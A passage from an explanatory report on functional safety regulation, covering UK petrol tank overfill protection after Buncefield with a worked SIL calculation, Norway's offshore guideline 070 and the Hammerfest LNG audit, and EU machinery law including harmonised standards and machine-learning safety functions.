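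- The operator should carry out a risk assessment to find out whether the tank needs more than SIL 1, and to show that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
- The system "should preferably be automatic", and should be physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge.
- The depot receiving the petrol should be able to stop the flow with its own valves, without relying on someone at the far end of the pipeline.

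The SIL 1 minimum closes a gap in the standard that let a company with a lax risk target calculate that its tank needed no rated protection. After 2009, the company's calculation could raise the requirement above SIL 1 but not reduce it below that level.

The word "preferably" is weaker than the Board's recommendation and weaker than another paragraph of the same report, where fully automatic protection to SIL 1 is the benchmark. The difference matters mostly for existing tanks. New and substantially modified sites should follow the guidance in full. Existing sites with tanks of this kind should too, but the group accepted that this may not always be reasonably practicable. If an operator can demonstrate that automatic shutdown would create more serious risks elsewhere, it may use other measures that achieve an equivalent result. For example, a valve that closes suddenly can send a damaging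 pressure surge back along a pipeline. The alternative must still include an overfill system of at least SIL 1, and if a person is part of that system, the operator must show that this person will be available and reliable.

Under Appendix 4 of the report, if an existing tank needs SIL 2 or higher, its protection should comply fully with BS EN 61511. If it needs only SIL 1, the operator may be able to improve and keep a system that falls short of the standard, with the degree of compliance agreed with the regulator case by case.

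Operators had six months from publication to compare their tanks with the new guidance, and nine months to agree an improvement plan with the regulator. Formally, the report was still guidance. It says that anyone who follows it will "normally be doing enough to comply with the law", and that other measures may also comply. The 2007 report had stated more definitely that its measures would meet the minimum legal standard. By 2011, the COMAH Competent Authority was describing agreed standards for all British sites storing large volumes of petrol, and a systematic programme of upgrades that it was monitoring.

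### One tank, worked through

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is one accepted way of finding the SIL. The analyst lists everything that could start an overflow, estimates how often each would happen, and multiplies by the chance that each safeguard fails and the chance that an overflow kills people. HSE's 2007 report contains a complete example for a petrol tank, and the 2009 guidance has stricter rules on what an analyst may count. Applying those rules to the example shows how much depends on one safeguard.

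The example has three possible causes of an overflow. The first safeguard, an alarm driven by the tank gauge and the operator who responds to it, fails one time in ten.

| Cause | Times a year | Times a year that the gauge alarm also fails |
|---|---|---|
| Staff overestimate the room left in the tank | 0.052 | 0.0052 |
| Staff send the petrol to the wrong tank | 0.0052 | 0.00052 |
| The gauge sticks and nobody notices | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
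| Total | 0.0578 | 0.00632 |

The last cause gets no benefit from the alarm, because a stuck gauge cannot trigger it. This is what happened at Buncefield.

An overflow does not always kill. The example gives a 0.4 chance that nobody notices it in time, a 0.3 chance that the vapour finds a spark, a 0.05 chance that people are close by, and a 0.8 chance that they die:

0.4 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.0048

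The target is that an explosion killing between two and ten people should happen no more than once in a million years, or 0.000001 times a year. The remaining safeguard is the independent high-level system. Its highest acceptable probability of failure is the target divided by everything else:

0.000001 ÷ (0.00632 × 0.0048) = 0.033

That is SIL 1. The example's independent system is an alarm that several people in the control room can answer. Its probability of failure, counting both the equipment and the people, is 0.017, which is well within the limit.

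But two of the three causes are mistakes by staff, and the person who has to answer the gauge alarm may be the one who made the mistake. The 2009 guidance describes the simplest and most cautious approach as assuming that someone whose error starts the event will not respond correctly to a later alarm. Without the gauge alarm, the independent system faces 0.0578 demands a year instead of 0.00632:

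0.000001 ÷ (0.0578 × 0.0048) = 0.0036

This is SIL 2. The tank's equipment has not changed, but its independent alarm now misses the target by a factor of nearly five.

At SIL 2, the depot needs an automatic trip. The 2009 guidance supports the view that a function that depends on a human response cannot claim SIL 2, so the alarm would not qualify even with better training. If the tank is old, the depot also loses the flexibility that the guidance allows at SIL 1. The operator therefore has a strong interest in keeping the gauge alarm in the calculation, and can try to do so by having a human reliability specialist show that the person would notice and correct the error in time.

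A tank that misses the target can still be legal. The resulting frequency, about once in 212,000 years, is tolerable on the 2009 report's risk matrix if the operator has done everything reasonably practicable. The operator could still argue that an automatic trip would cost too much for the safety it adds, but under British law the operator would have to prove it.

Buncefield also changed how many deaths analysts assume an overflow could cause, which can affect the required SIL as much as the alarm does. Before the accident, an analyst might have expected a fire that killed one person on the site. Under the 2009 guidance, analysts assume an explosion instead, and count anyone within 250 metres as killed unless they are in a building designed to withstand it. In the matrix, the tolerable frequency for one death is ten times that for two to ten deaths and 100 times that for 11 to 50. With the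 gauge alarm counted and the other figures unchanged, the independent system could fail one time in three if one death were expected, which is below SIL 1. If more than ten were expected, it could fail only one time in 300, which is SIL 2.

Some of the example's other figures are open to dispute. Operators had quoted the 0.3 chance of ignition from data on offshore blowouts, and the 2009 guidance warns that it does not apply directly to a spill like Buncefield's. For a large, long-lasting cloud, the probability approaches 1. Setting it to 1 lowers the acceptable failure probability from 0.033 to 0.0099, which is just inside SIL 2 even if the gauge alarm is counted. An analyst may also count the chance that the weather is calm enough for such a cloud to form, which would raise the acceptable failure probability again.

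### What HSE found in operators' own studies

HSE reviewed a sample of the LOPA studies that operators produced soon after the accident and listed the common failings in a 2009 research report, RR716. Operators had been too optimistic about human error and had counted the benefit of the same person's work twice. They had ignored faults that could disable several pieces of equipment together, assumed valve reliability they could not justify, and used failure data that their own site's experience did not support. Their lists of possible causes were incomplete, so they may have underestimated how often the protection would have to work.

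Some had also misused the risk target, for example by applying a limit meant for all the hazards at a site to a single event. If a depot with ten identical tanks wants to limit their total risk to once in a million years, the limit for each tank is once in ten million years. In the worked example, dividing the limit among the tanks is enough on its own to raise the requirement from SIL 1 to SIL 2.

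Most of these errors make a tank look safer than it is. That need not mean anyone cheated, since the list also includes real difficulties, such as scarce data on gauge failures and uncertainty about whether a vapour cloud would explode. Even the task group's published example relied on operators for both of its safeguards, with a note that a major distraction could defeat them together. Still, a firm that does its own calculation and pays for the safeguards it requires has a reason to accept favourable figures. The 2009 guidance therefore limits what a firm may claim. For instance, an alarm outside the standard's requirements can count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk. To claim more, a depot must design and manage the whole alarm function, including the human response, as a SIL 1 system.

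### The fines

The criminal proceedings ended at St Albans Crown Court on 16 July 2010. The COMAH Competent Authority gives the outcome for the five companies.

| Company | Part in the accident | Total fines |
|---|---|---|
| Total UK | Ran the site from day to day | £2,600,000 |
| Hertfordshire Oil Storage | Legally the operator | £1,450,000 |
| British Pipeline Agency | Ran a neighbouring site whose containment also leaked | £300,000 |
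| Motherwell Control Systems 2003 | Installed the switch and maintained the gauge | £1,000 |
| TAV Engineering | Designed and made the switch | £1,000 |

The court also ordered the defendants to pay £4,081,000 in costs, almost as much as the fines combined. The civil claims over the damage were separate and come up later with other court decisions.

None of the charges was for departing from BS EN 61511. Total admitted breaches of the general duties to employees and the public. After a trial, Hertfordshire Oil Storage was convicted of breaching the central duty in the COMAH regulations, which is to take all measures necessary to prevent a major accident. It had relied heavily on Total and on contractors, but according to the regulators' account, an operator cannot delegate its legal obligations.

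Motherwell and TAV were also convicted after a trial, under the 1974 Act's duty to people other than a firm's own employees. The verdicts confirm that a supplier can be criminally liable for what happens at a plant it does not run. But a £1,000 fine gives a supplier little reason to pay in advance for a change like the one TAV made after the accident, when it added a pin that stopped the lever from dropping below the horizontal. The fines may reflect what the two firms could afford more than how seriously the court took their failings, but a small supplier of critical parts can often expect its fine to be limited in the same way.

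The financial pressure therefore fell on the operators, who could pass it on by demanding more from their suppliers, but at Buncefield they had not done so. The regulators found that the depot had no formal contract with Motherwell suited to safety-critical work, and that Total's evaluation of contractors covered personal protection on site but not technical ability. Larger fines might have given Total a reason to examine its contractors more closely, but only if it had been weighing the risk. The sentencing judge, Mr Justice Calvert-Smith, attributed the failings less to cost-cutting than to slackness, inefficiency and complacency. A complacent company is unlikely to respond much to a fine it does not expect, and a regulator who sets a deadline and then visits to check is more likely to get its attention.

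## Norway: an industry guideline recommended by the offshore regulator

After Buncefield, the British regulator and the fuel industry agreed a minimum SIL for one kind of petrol tank. By then the Norwegian offshore industry had minimum SILs for a range of common safety functions, first published in 2001 as guideline 070. Norway's rules on safety functions don't mention the guideline or IEC 61508, but the regulator recommends both. A company that chooses something else must be able to document that its solution meets the rules.

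Norway's offshore regulator is the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, usually called Havtil. It was called the Petroleum Safety Authority until 2024, and it supervises offshore installations and some petroleum plants on land.

### A binding rule and the guidelines beside it

The binding rule for a platform's shutdown system is Havtil's *§ 8 Safety functions*, part of the Facilities Regulations. It requires an installation to have the functions it needs to detect abnormal conditions, stop them from developing into accidents and limit the damage if an accident happens. The company must set performance requirements for these functions, and the control room must have the status of the active ones. The pressure vessel from earlier must therefore have something to stop it from bursting, but the rule doesn't specify whether that protection may fail once in 20 demands or once in 2,000.

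The guidelines to the regulations fill that gap. In the version updated in December 2025, Havtil recommends that companies base the design of active safety functions on IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and two offshore safety standards, ISO 13702 and NORSOK S-001, which is part of the Norwegian petroleum industry's own series. Guideline 070, from the industry association Offshore Norge, "should be used in addition" (English wording from Havtil's *Guidelines regarding the facilities regulations*, 2024). For functions built from electrical, electronic or programmable systems, companies should also use IEC 61508 and guideline 070 to decide how well each function must perform.

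This passage omits IEC 61511, which is odd because guideline 070 covers that standard and most of the guideline's users are expected to work mainly with it. Havtil (2026) has proposed adding IEC 61511 and limiting ISO 13849 to machines. Havtil sent the proposal out for consultation on 25 June 2026 and a revised version six days later, according to the revised version's covering letter, *Revidert høring av endringer i HMS-regelverket for petroleumsvirksomheten* (2026).

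### What a recommendation does in law

A binding rule links the two levels. Under Havtil's *§ 24 Use of recognised standards*, part of the Framework Regulations, a company that uses a recommended standard "can normally assume that the regulatory requirements have been met". A company that uses another solution must be able to document that the solution fulfils the requirements. The rule leaves the choice of standards to the guidelines. In Britain, the equivalent assurance is HSE policy rather than law.

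In the guidelines, "shall" repeats a binding requirement, "should" marks the authorities' recommended solution, and "can" marks an alternative of equal standing, such as a maritime standard in place of a NORSOK one. The guidelines use "should" for both IEC 61508 and guideline 070. A company may therefore choose another solution without getting a permit or explaining its reasons in advance, provided it has documented that its solution works as well. Havtil may not see this documentation until an audit.

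A company that departs from a recommended standard still cannot ignore it, because Havtil treats recommended standards as key to interpreting the regulations and deciding what level of safety they require. An engineer who wants to show that their own method protects a vessel adequately will therefore probably compare it with IEC 61508. Havtil also discourages combining parts of several standards. A company that took its failure targets from IEC 61508 and its testing rules from another standard would have to document that the combination was equally safe.

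The reference list specifies the edition of each document, at present the second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, and revision 06 of guideline 070, from October 2023. When the third edition of IEC 61508 appears, Havtil will keep recommending the second until it changes the list. But Havtil also normally assumes that new installations will use standards once they are published. A company designing a platform after the third edition appears but before the list changes could cite § 24 for the old edition, but would be wise to read the new one too. The gap should be short, since Havtil updates the regulations every year.

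For older installations, the new standards should apply to major rebuilding and modifications. A company that does not use them should have a safety reason, for example that new equipment would create a particular risk alongside the old. The Norwegian text does not list cost as a reason, so on this point it is stricter than the British duty. But it does not call for owners to bring unmodified platforms up to the new standards.

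The rules for the external environment work differently, because the regulations sometimes name a guideline directly, which makes it binding. For example, companies must follow a document called M-300 when they monitor pollution around offshore fields, because the authorities want everyone to do it the same way. The drawback is that each new version of M-300 requires an amendment to the regulations, and the 2026 proposal changes several sections just to insert a new date. Recommended standards are easier to replace, though perhaps only slightly, since Havtil consults on those changes in the same package.

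### How guideline 070 arrives at a SIL

Operators, equipment vendors, engineering companies, contractors and consultants wrote the guideline together in autumn 2000, with funding from the industry association. It had grown to 250 pages by its fourth revision, Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2020). The association is now called Offshore Norge. The current text, revision 06, makes only minor adjustments to the previous one, according to Offshore Norge's *Recommended guidelines for the Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511*.

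Guideline 070 bases its minimum SILs on what typical equipment can achieve, whereas IEC 61508 derives the reliability that a trip needs from the tolerable risk. For each common function, the guideline describes a typical arrangement of sensor, logic and valve, estimates the probability of failure it can achieve using data supported by industry experience, and sets the SIL band containing that estimate as the minimum. The functions include process shutdown, emergency shutdown, fire and gas detection, and some functions of blowout preventers, the heavy valves that seal a well.

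The example below is a process shutdown function that closes the inlet valve when pressure in the vessel is too high. The failure rates are invented, and the function gets a full test once a year. As before, the average probability of failure is roughly the failure rate multiplied by half the test interval.

| Part | Hidden dangerous failures a year | Average probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
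| Pressure sensor | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Logic | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Shutdown valve | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Whole function | 0.015 | 0.0075 |

A probability of 0.0075 lies in the SIL 2 band, so SIL 2 would become the minimum for every function of this type. The calculation includes no term for an accident or for the number of people nearby.

Suppose instead that the function has to isolate a whole process segment, and that four valves must all close:

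0.002 + 0.0005 + (4 × 0.005) = 0.0225

Now only SIL 1 is achievable. That level allows a probability of failure of up to 0.1, so a segment more than four times as likely to fail as this one would still qualify. For some functions of this kind, the guideline therefore adds a specific limit on the probability of failure.

The method's weakness is that a function can meet the minimum SIL and still leave too much risk. The vessel in the first section needed a trip with a failure probability of at most 0.005. The one-valve function has a failure probability of 0.0075, which meets the minimum SIL, but the vessel would burst one and a half times as often as its owner tolerates. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association warns that meeting the minimum SILs does not guarantee that the whole installation meets its risk limits, so the operator still needs a quantitative risk assessment of the facility.

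### When the design deviates

A minimum SIL applies only if the design meets all the assumptions behind it. An operator therefore has to compare its own safety function with the typical one and, where they differ, use a risk-based method from IEC 61508 or IEC 61511, such as layer of protection analysis.

If a vessel has four inlets and the trip must close all of them, the value worked out for one valve no longer applies. The value for four valves is 0.0225, which is 4.5 times the same limit of 0.005. Testing every three months instead of every year would reduce it to about 0.0056, still slightly above the limit. The operator would probably have to add a second valve on each inlet or rely on a relief valve as well. Vessels with several inlets are common enough that the guideline has a separate appendix on them.

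It is less clear whether an operator with a standard design may use a risk-based calculation to justify a SIL below the guideline's minimum. The guideline presents its values as an alternative to such a calculation, which suggests that a company may choose the calculation and accept the result. But the values are called minimums, and Havtil recommends the guideline in addition to IEC 61508. A company that claimed SIL 1 where the guideline has SIL 2 would probably need at least the documentation that § 24 requires.

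### Are fixed minimums a good idea?

The industry's arguments for fixed values are mostly practical. Fixed values save analysis and give two engineers the same answer for the same function. They also require new equipment to match the level that similar equipment has reached in service. The association limits their use to standard solutions with relevant operating experience and well-understood risks.

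The errors that HSE found in British tank studies after Buncefield are a stronger argument for published SILs than convenience is, because an analyst who has to start from a published SIL has fewer figures to estimate too optimistically.

Critics can object that the industry wrote its own minimum. Operators pay for safety functions and vendors sell them, so both gain from a level that ordinary equipment already reaches. Defenders can answer that the guideline has legal weight only because Havtil recommends it, and that Havtil can stop doing so. Unions also have a say in the regulations, through a forum of employers, employees and government that Havtil chairs. This only partly answers the objection, because the forum deals with the regulations, and the list of those who wrote the guideline includes neither unions nor the regulator. Havtil also depends on the association to maintain the text.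 After another of the association's guidelines, number 117, was deleted, Havtil had to redirect its advice on handing over wells to a NORSOK standard (Havtil, 2025).

Using past performance as a target is harder to defend. If typical valves are mediocre, the minimum will be mediocre too, and better valves raise it only when someone revises the guideline. The facility's risk assessment is meant to identify cases where typical performance is not good enough, but it adds up many risks, so an acceptable total can hide a weak function. The best defense is probably that a minimum based on experience at least prevents decline, but this is true only if companies check that their equipment still performs as well as the guideline assumes.

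### The audit of Hammerfest LNG

In February 2025 Havtil examined this at Hammerfest LNG, a plant in northern Norway where the energy company Equinor cools natural gas into liquid for export. The plant is on land, so Havtil's *Technical and operational regulations* apply instead of the Facilities Regulations. It started up in 2007, three years before those regulations and their reference to IEC 61511. Equinor still works on the basis that the plant should follow IEC 61508, IEC 61511 and guideline 070. The shutdown systems were delivered in accordance with those documents, but the fire and gas system was not. The plant had exempted it internally as "proven in use", based on operating experience.

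Havtil found five nonconformities. Equinor's condition report for 2024 showed that some groups of equipment, including sensors and valves, were failing more often than the design assumed. The company had collected failure data but had not used it to check whether the safety functions still met their requirements, and it relied largely on generic data instead of data from the plant. The last verification report for the emergency shutdown system was from 2014, so nobody had systematically adjusted the test intervals since.

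If the valve in the one-valve function above fails twice as often as assumed, the function's probability of failure rises from 0.0075 to 0.0125, and it drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1 even though its parts are the same. Testing every six months would bring the probability back down to about 0.006, but a company can make that correction only if it compares its failure data with the rate assumed in the design.

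Other findings concerned daily operation. Staff sometimes block a safety function, for example during maintenance, and it then gives no protection, whatever SIL its design achieved. The control room could not see every block on its screens, and a separate log had 90 entries, several of them two or three years old.

Havtil cited a section of the regulations on the effectiveness of maintenance for the failure rates, and sections on barriers and safety functions for the unused failure data. Its reasoning mentioned IEC 61511 on a lesser point, the plant's nine-year interval for testing the software in its safety systems. Havtil had seen no assessment to support that interval, and nothing to show how the company complied with the standard's chapter on operation and maintenance, but the rule it cited on this point was also a regulation.

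## The European Union: presumption of conformity for machinery

A Norwegian offshore company that uses a recommended standard can normally assume it has met the rules. European Union law gives machine builders a firmer assurance. If a builder follows a standard on an official list, the authorities in every member state must treat the machine as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show that something is wrong with the machine or the standard.

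The rule, known as the presumption of conformity, is in Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), usually called the Machinery Directive. It applies only to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Directive defines a harmonised standard as a "non-binding technical specification". The presumption begins when the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. The Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027 and keeps the presumption.

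### One machine on its way to market

The machine in the first section has a blade that must stop when someone lifts the cover. Before selling it, the builder must assess its risks, including foreseeable misuse such as a cleaner reaching in too early. The builder must then meet the essential health and safety requirements in the Directive's first annex.

Requirement 1.2.1, on control systems, is the most important one for the cover. Hardware or software faults, errors in the logic and foreseeable human mistakes must not lead to a hazardous situation. Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.

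The requirement contains no number. Read literally, it forbids any fault that leaves the blade spinning under an open cover, which no engineer can guarantee. The annex accepts that current technology may not achieve its objectives in full, and in that case the builder must come as close as possible. A standard turns this into a figure. The cover function needs SIL 2, which for a function in frequent use means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If the machine runs for 4,000 hours a year, the limit is:

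0.000001 × 4,000 = 0.004 dangerous failures a year

That is one failure in 250 years for a single machine, or four a year across a thousand machines of the same model. A builder who had chosen this figure independently might struggle to defend it after an accident. Taking it from a listed standard gives the builder a presumption that it satisfies 1.2.1, provided that SIL 2 was the right level for the risk.

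The builder then compiles a technical file, writes the instructions, carries out the required conformity assessment, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the machine. For most machines, nobody outside the company checks any of this before the sale. No member state may block a machine that complies with the Directive, and this access to the whole EU market is probably as strong a reason to follow the standards as the legal protection.

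National market surveillance authorities check machines after they go on sale. If a CE-marked machine is liable to endanger people in normal or foreseeable use, the member state must withdraw it, ban it or restrict its sale, even if the machine was presumed to conform. The state must also tell the Commission whether the machine failed an essential requirement, the builder misapplied a standard, or the standard was inadequate.

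### Types A, B and C, and the place of IEC 61508

Listed machinery standards come in three types, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/436* (2019) explains.

| Type | What it covers | What a builder gains by following it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Basic concepts and design principles for all machines | No full presumption, because the standard is too general |
| B | One aspect of safety, or one kind of safeguard, across many machines | A presumption for that aspect, if a C-type standard or the builder's risk assessment shows that the solution is adequate for the machine |
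| C | One category of machine, such as loader cranes or combine harvesters | A presumption for the requirements it covers, on the basis of the builder's risk assessment |

Where a C-type standard differs from an A-type or B-type standard, the C-type standard takes precedence.

EN ISO 13849-1 and EN IEC 62061, the two standards for machine controls, are both B-type, so the condition attached to that type applies to functional safety. Suppose the builder of the blade machine underestimates the risk, chooses SIL 1 and follows EN IEC 62061 perfectly. The builder has a correctly designed SIL 1 function, but an authority can still object that the machine needed SIL 2. A C-type standard that specifies the level for that kind of machine removes most of this uncertainty.

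IEC 61508 gives no presumption of conformity because it is not on the list. The European standards bodies adopted it as EN 61508, but adoption alone has no effect under Article 7. The standard would also fit the Directive poorly, because it covers a system's whole life, whereas the Directive deals with a product at the point of sale. Machine builders still encounter IEC 61508 indirectly, since EN IEC 62061 refers designers of complex electronics to it.

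The Commission set out the current EU list in a 2023 decision and has amended it several times, most recently in 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/546, which Packaging Gateway reported on. Both control standards are on the list. Since leaving the EU, Britain has kept a parallel list of "designated standards" that covers England, Wales and Scotland. The Department for Business and Trade's *Notice of Publication 0132/26* (2026), dated 18 March, lists EN ISO 13849-1:2023 and EN IEC 62061:2021 as B-type standards, but does not include IEC 61508 among its A-type or B-type standards. The department published the complete list again in August in *Notice of Publication 0139/26* (2026). Northern Ireland instead follows the EU's machinery rules under the Windsor Framework, its post-Brexit trade arrangement, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Regulation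 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

### When a notified body must check the machine

A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state appoints to assess products before sale. It may examine a sample machine, or approve and monitor the builder's quality system. Whether a builder needs one depends on the kind of machine and on which standards the builder follows.

| Machine | Under the Directive | Under the Regulation, from 20 January 2027 |
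|---|---|---|
| Not on the list of higher-risk products | Builder checks its own work | Same |
| Hand-fed saws, metal presses, person detectors and similar, built fully to listed standards that cover all relevant requirements | Builder may check its own work | Same, but the standards must be specific to that category |
| The same products, built any other way | Notified body | Notified body |
| Vehicle lifts, cartridge-operated tools and a few others | As in the two rows above | Notified body in every case |
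| Safety functions with self-evolving machine learning | No special rule | Notified body in every case |

"Logic units to ensure safety functions" are also among the higher-risk products. Because IEC 61508 gives no presumption of conformity, a company that designs a safety controller to that standard alone and sells it separately has to have a notified body examine it, which adds fees and delays.

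### Building without a listed standard

A builder who uses no harmonised standard must prove that the machine meets each relevant essential requirement. The Directive does not require proof that the builder's method is as good as the standard, so on paper it is more permissive than HSE's test for firms that depart from good practice. The two tests are probably close in practice, because an inspector who has to decide whether a fault "leads to hazardous situations" needs something to compare the design with, and the listed standard is the obvious choice.

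The builder of the blade machine might use IEC 61508 directly. The calculations, software records and test results would be good evidence for requirement 1.2.1, and many inspectors would accept them, but the builder would have to explain why they satisfy the requirement. If the machine is built to EN IEC 62061 instead, an authority that challenges it has to explain why it fails to meet the requirement.

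Small builders bear most of this burden. A large company can pay specialists to write a justification and defend it in several countries, but a workshop that makes 20 machines a year can hardly afford to, so it usually buys the standard instead.

### When the listed standard is wrong

If a listed standard is defective, builders across Europe may all make the same mistake by following it. Any member state, or the Commission, can raise a formal objection before a committee. After hearing the committee's opinion, the Commission can keep, withdraw or restrict the listing. A restriction removes the presumption of conformity only for the faulty part.

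The general standard for earth-moving machines, EN 474-1, shows how long it can take to fix a defective standard. Its clause on how much the driver can see did not satisfy the law, so the European Commission restricted the listing in January 2015. The standards body CEN issued an improved version in 2018, but it still did not deal with hydraulic excavators. In March 2019 the Commission listed the new version with a narrower restriction, for excavators only. An excavator builder who followed the clause still had to show by other means that the driver could see people nearby. The revision of the standard for industrial and garage doors was less successful, because it fixed none of the problems that had led to a restriction in 2015.

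Britain has the same power over its own list. In March 2026 the Department for Business and Trade restricted the standard for mains-powered garden shredders whose cutting parts can turn faster than 300 times a minute. Machines that follow the standard are no longer presumed to meet the legal requirements on foreseeable misuse or ejected objects.

Restrictions appear in the official list but not in an engineer's copy of the standard, and they protect people only if builders notice them. Withdrawal dates can also change. In its March 2019 decision, the Commission withdrew an old standard on unexpected start-up with effect from the same day, even though it promised builders time to adapt in the preamble. The European Commission's *Summary of references of harmonised standards published in the Official Journal* (2024) lists 19 September 2020 as the end of the presumption and cites a November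 2019 decision, so the Commission apparently corrected itself. Withdrawal can also be contentious when the old standard is popular, as EN 954-1, the predecessor of EN ISO 13849-1, was.

The Directive also lets the Commission require every member state to ban or restrict machines that share a dangerous feature because the standard was deficient. A builder who complied fully with the standard can therefore lose the right to sell the machine.

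### Is a harmonised standard law?

Under the Directive, the answer is no, but a later ruling by the EU's Court of Justice complicates it. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14, 2016), a building company had bought crushed stone for the foundations of a youth centre in Dublin. The floors and ceilings cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The contract referred to an Irish version of a harmonised standard, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret that standard. The Court of Justice held that it could, because a harmonised standard with a published reference forms part of EU law.

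The Court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was of merchantable quality under a contract of sale. The same reasoning suggests that a machine builder can rely on the presumption against a market surveillance authority, but cannot assume that it will settle a customer's claim.

After this judgment the Commission began listing standards more formally. Until 2018 it published lists of machinery standards in the C series of the Official Journal, which carries notices and information. Since March 2019 it has published them as formal decisions in the L series, which carries legislation.

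It's hard to explain why people should have to pay to read a standard that is part of EU law. Two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which claim copyright. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal, but the Court of Justice overturned it in March 2024 (C-588/21 P). It held that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, since people must be able to find out what the law requires of them and how it protects them. It also accepted that the administrative work and cost can make it difficult in practice to prove conformity without the standard.

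Defenders of the old arrangement have a serious argument about money. Sales of standards help to fund the bodies that write them, and much of the text belongs to ISO and IEC. If Europe gave their standards away, ISO and IEC might stop letting Europe adopt them, and builders could end up designing the same machine to two sets of standards. Defenders can add that the law's essential requirements are in the Directive, which is free to read.

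Requirement 1.2.1 is a poor example for that last point. Someone who reads only the Directive learns that faults must not cause hazards, but not that four dangerous failures a year across a thousand machines may be acceptable. The price of the standard is a small part of a builder's project, but a worker who has lost a finger, or a union representative who wants to know whether the cover switch was good enough, may have no budget for it. The Court's view of the standard's legal effect therefore seems right, at least for control systems. The judgment concerned access to four documents, and the Court did not settle the funding problem or rule on whether harmonised standards can be protected by copyright.

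Another objection is that private committees, which include many manufacturers, end up deciding how safe machinery must be. The Commission requests and assesses the standards, governments can object to them, and the Directive requires member states to give employers and unions a way to influence them at national level. The excavator case shows that these checks have some effect, but the standard still had a gap four years after the first restriction.

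### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) applies from 20 January 2027. It applies directly, whereas member states had to write the Directive into their own laws. Builders have no period in which they can choose between the two. Machines placed on the market under the Directive before that date may stay on sale, and existing type-examination certificates remain valid until they expire.

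The new law expands requirement 1.2.1 so that control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks, where the risks call for it. It also requires a log of the safety software versions loaded since the sale. The log must remain available for five years so that an authority can check conformity.

Listings under the old law and the new one are separate. In January 2025 the Commission asked CEN and Cenelec, its counterpart for electrical standards, to prepare standards for the Regulation. The Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) set out new standards and fields in which old ones needed revision. According to the *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of the Commission's machinery expert group, the first list under the Regulation had not been published by late April 2026, though the Commission called it a priority.

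A delay would hurt some builders much more than others. The builder of an ordinary machine could still do its own assessment. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises builders in that position to base the risk assessment on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, to consider the state of science and technology as well. But the builder of a hand-fed circular saw may do its own assessment only if listed standards cover every relevant requirement. Without a list, that builder would need a notified body for a saw that would not have needed one a month earlier.

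The Regulation also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver a standard that does not meet the request. It may do so only if no suitable standard is listed or likely to be listed within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but the Commission must repeal them once a suitable standard is listed. As EU legislation they would be free to read, which would also address the complaint about having to pay to read the law, though the Commission would need the engineering knowledge to write them.

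### Safety functions that use machine learning

Suppose the builder replaces the cover switch with a camera and trains software to stop the blade when it recognises a hand. The Regulation requires a notified body to examine any safety function that relies on "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", even if the builder follows a harmonised standard. This applies whether the camera is a separate product or part of the machine, but if it is part of the machine, the notified body examines only the camera and its software. The Regulation reserves this requirement for products with a serious inherent risk and some further reason for caution, such as a lack of standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk of a new technology.

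The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The rule clearly covers a camera that keeps learning in the customer's factory. It is less clear whether it covers a camera whose software the builder trained once and then froze, as a cautious safety engineer would probably insist. Frozen software no longer evolves, so the ordinary meaning of the words suggests leaving it out. But the purpose of the rule is a reason to include it, since nobody can fully predict how trained software will respond to an unfamiliar image, whether or not it is still learning.

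The answer may make little difference at first for a frozen camera sold separately. Devices that detect people are already on the list of higher-risk products, and their makers need a notified body unless specific listed standards cover all the relevant requirements. Such standards will take time for machine learning. The dispute matters more to a builder who designs the frozen camera into an otherwise ordinary machine, because under the narrow reading that builder may assess it without a notified body.

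Machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must also stay within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. These machines may not change their own settings, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard. They must record data on their software's safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

### The Digital Omnibus of 2026

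The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk in certain safety roles. Machinery builders would originally have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the machinery law. In July 2026 the EU changed this through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which leaves only a few articles of the AI Act applying to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, describes the change as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a single manufacturer should no longer have to assess the AI component under one law and the complete machine under another.

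Until listed AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, a builder can rely on those listed under the AI Act. They give a presumption of conformity with the Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. This is an odd arrangement, because most of those requirements do not exist yet. (The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models are not part of it.)

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. They describe a forklift whose AI system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind a stack of boxes, so the emergency brake does not engage. Nobody can establish why, because no record exists. They call the period until August 2028 a two-year limbo.

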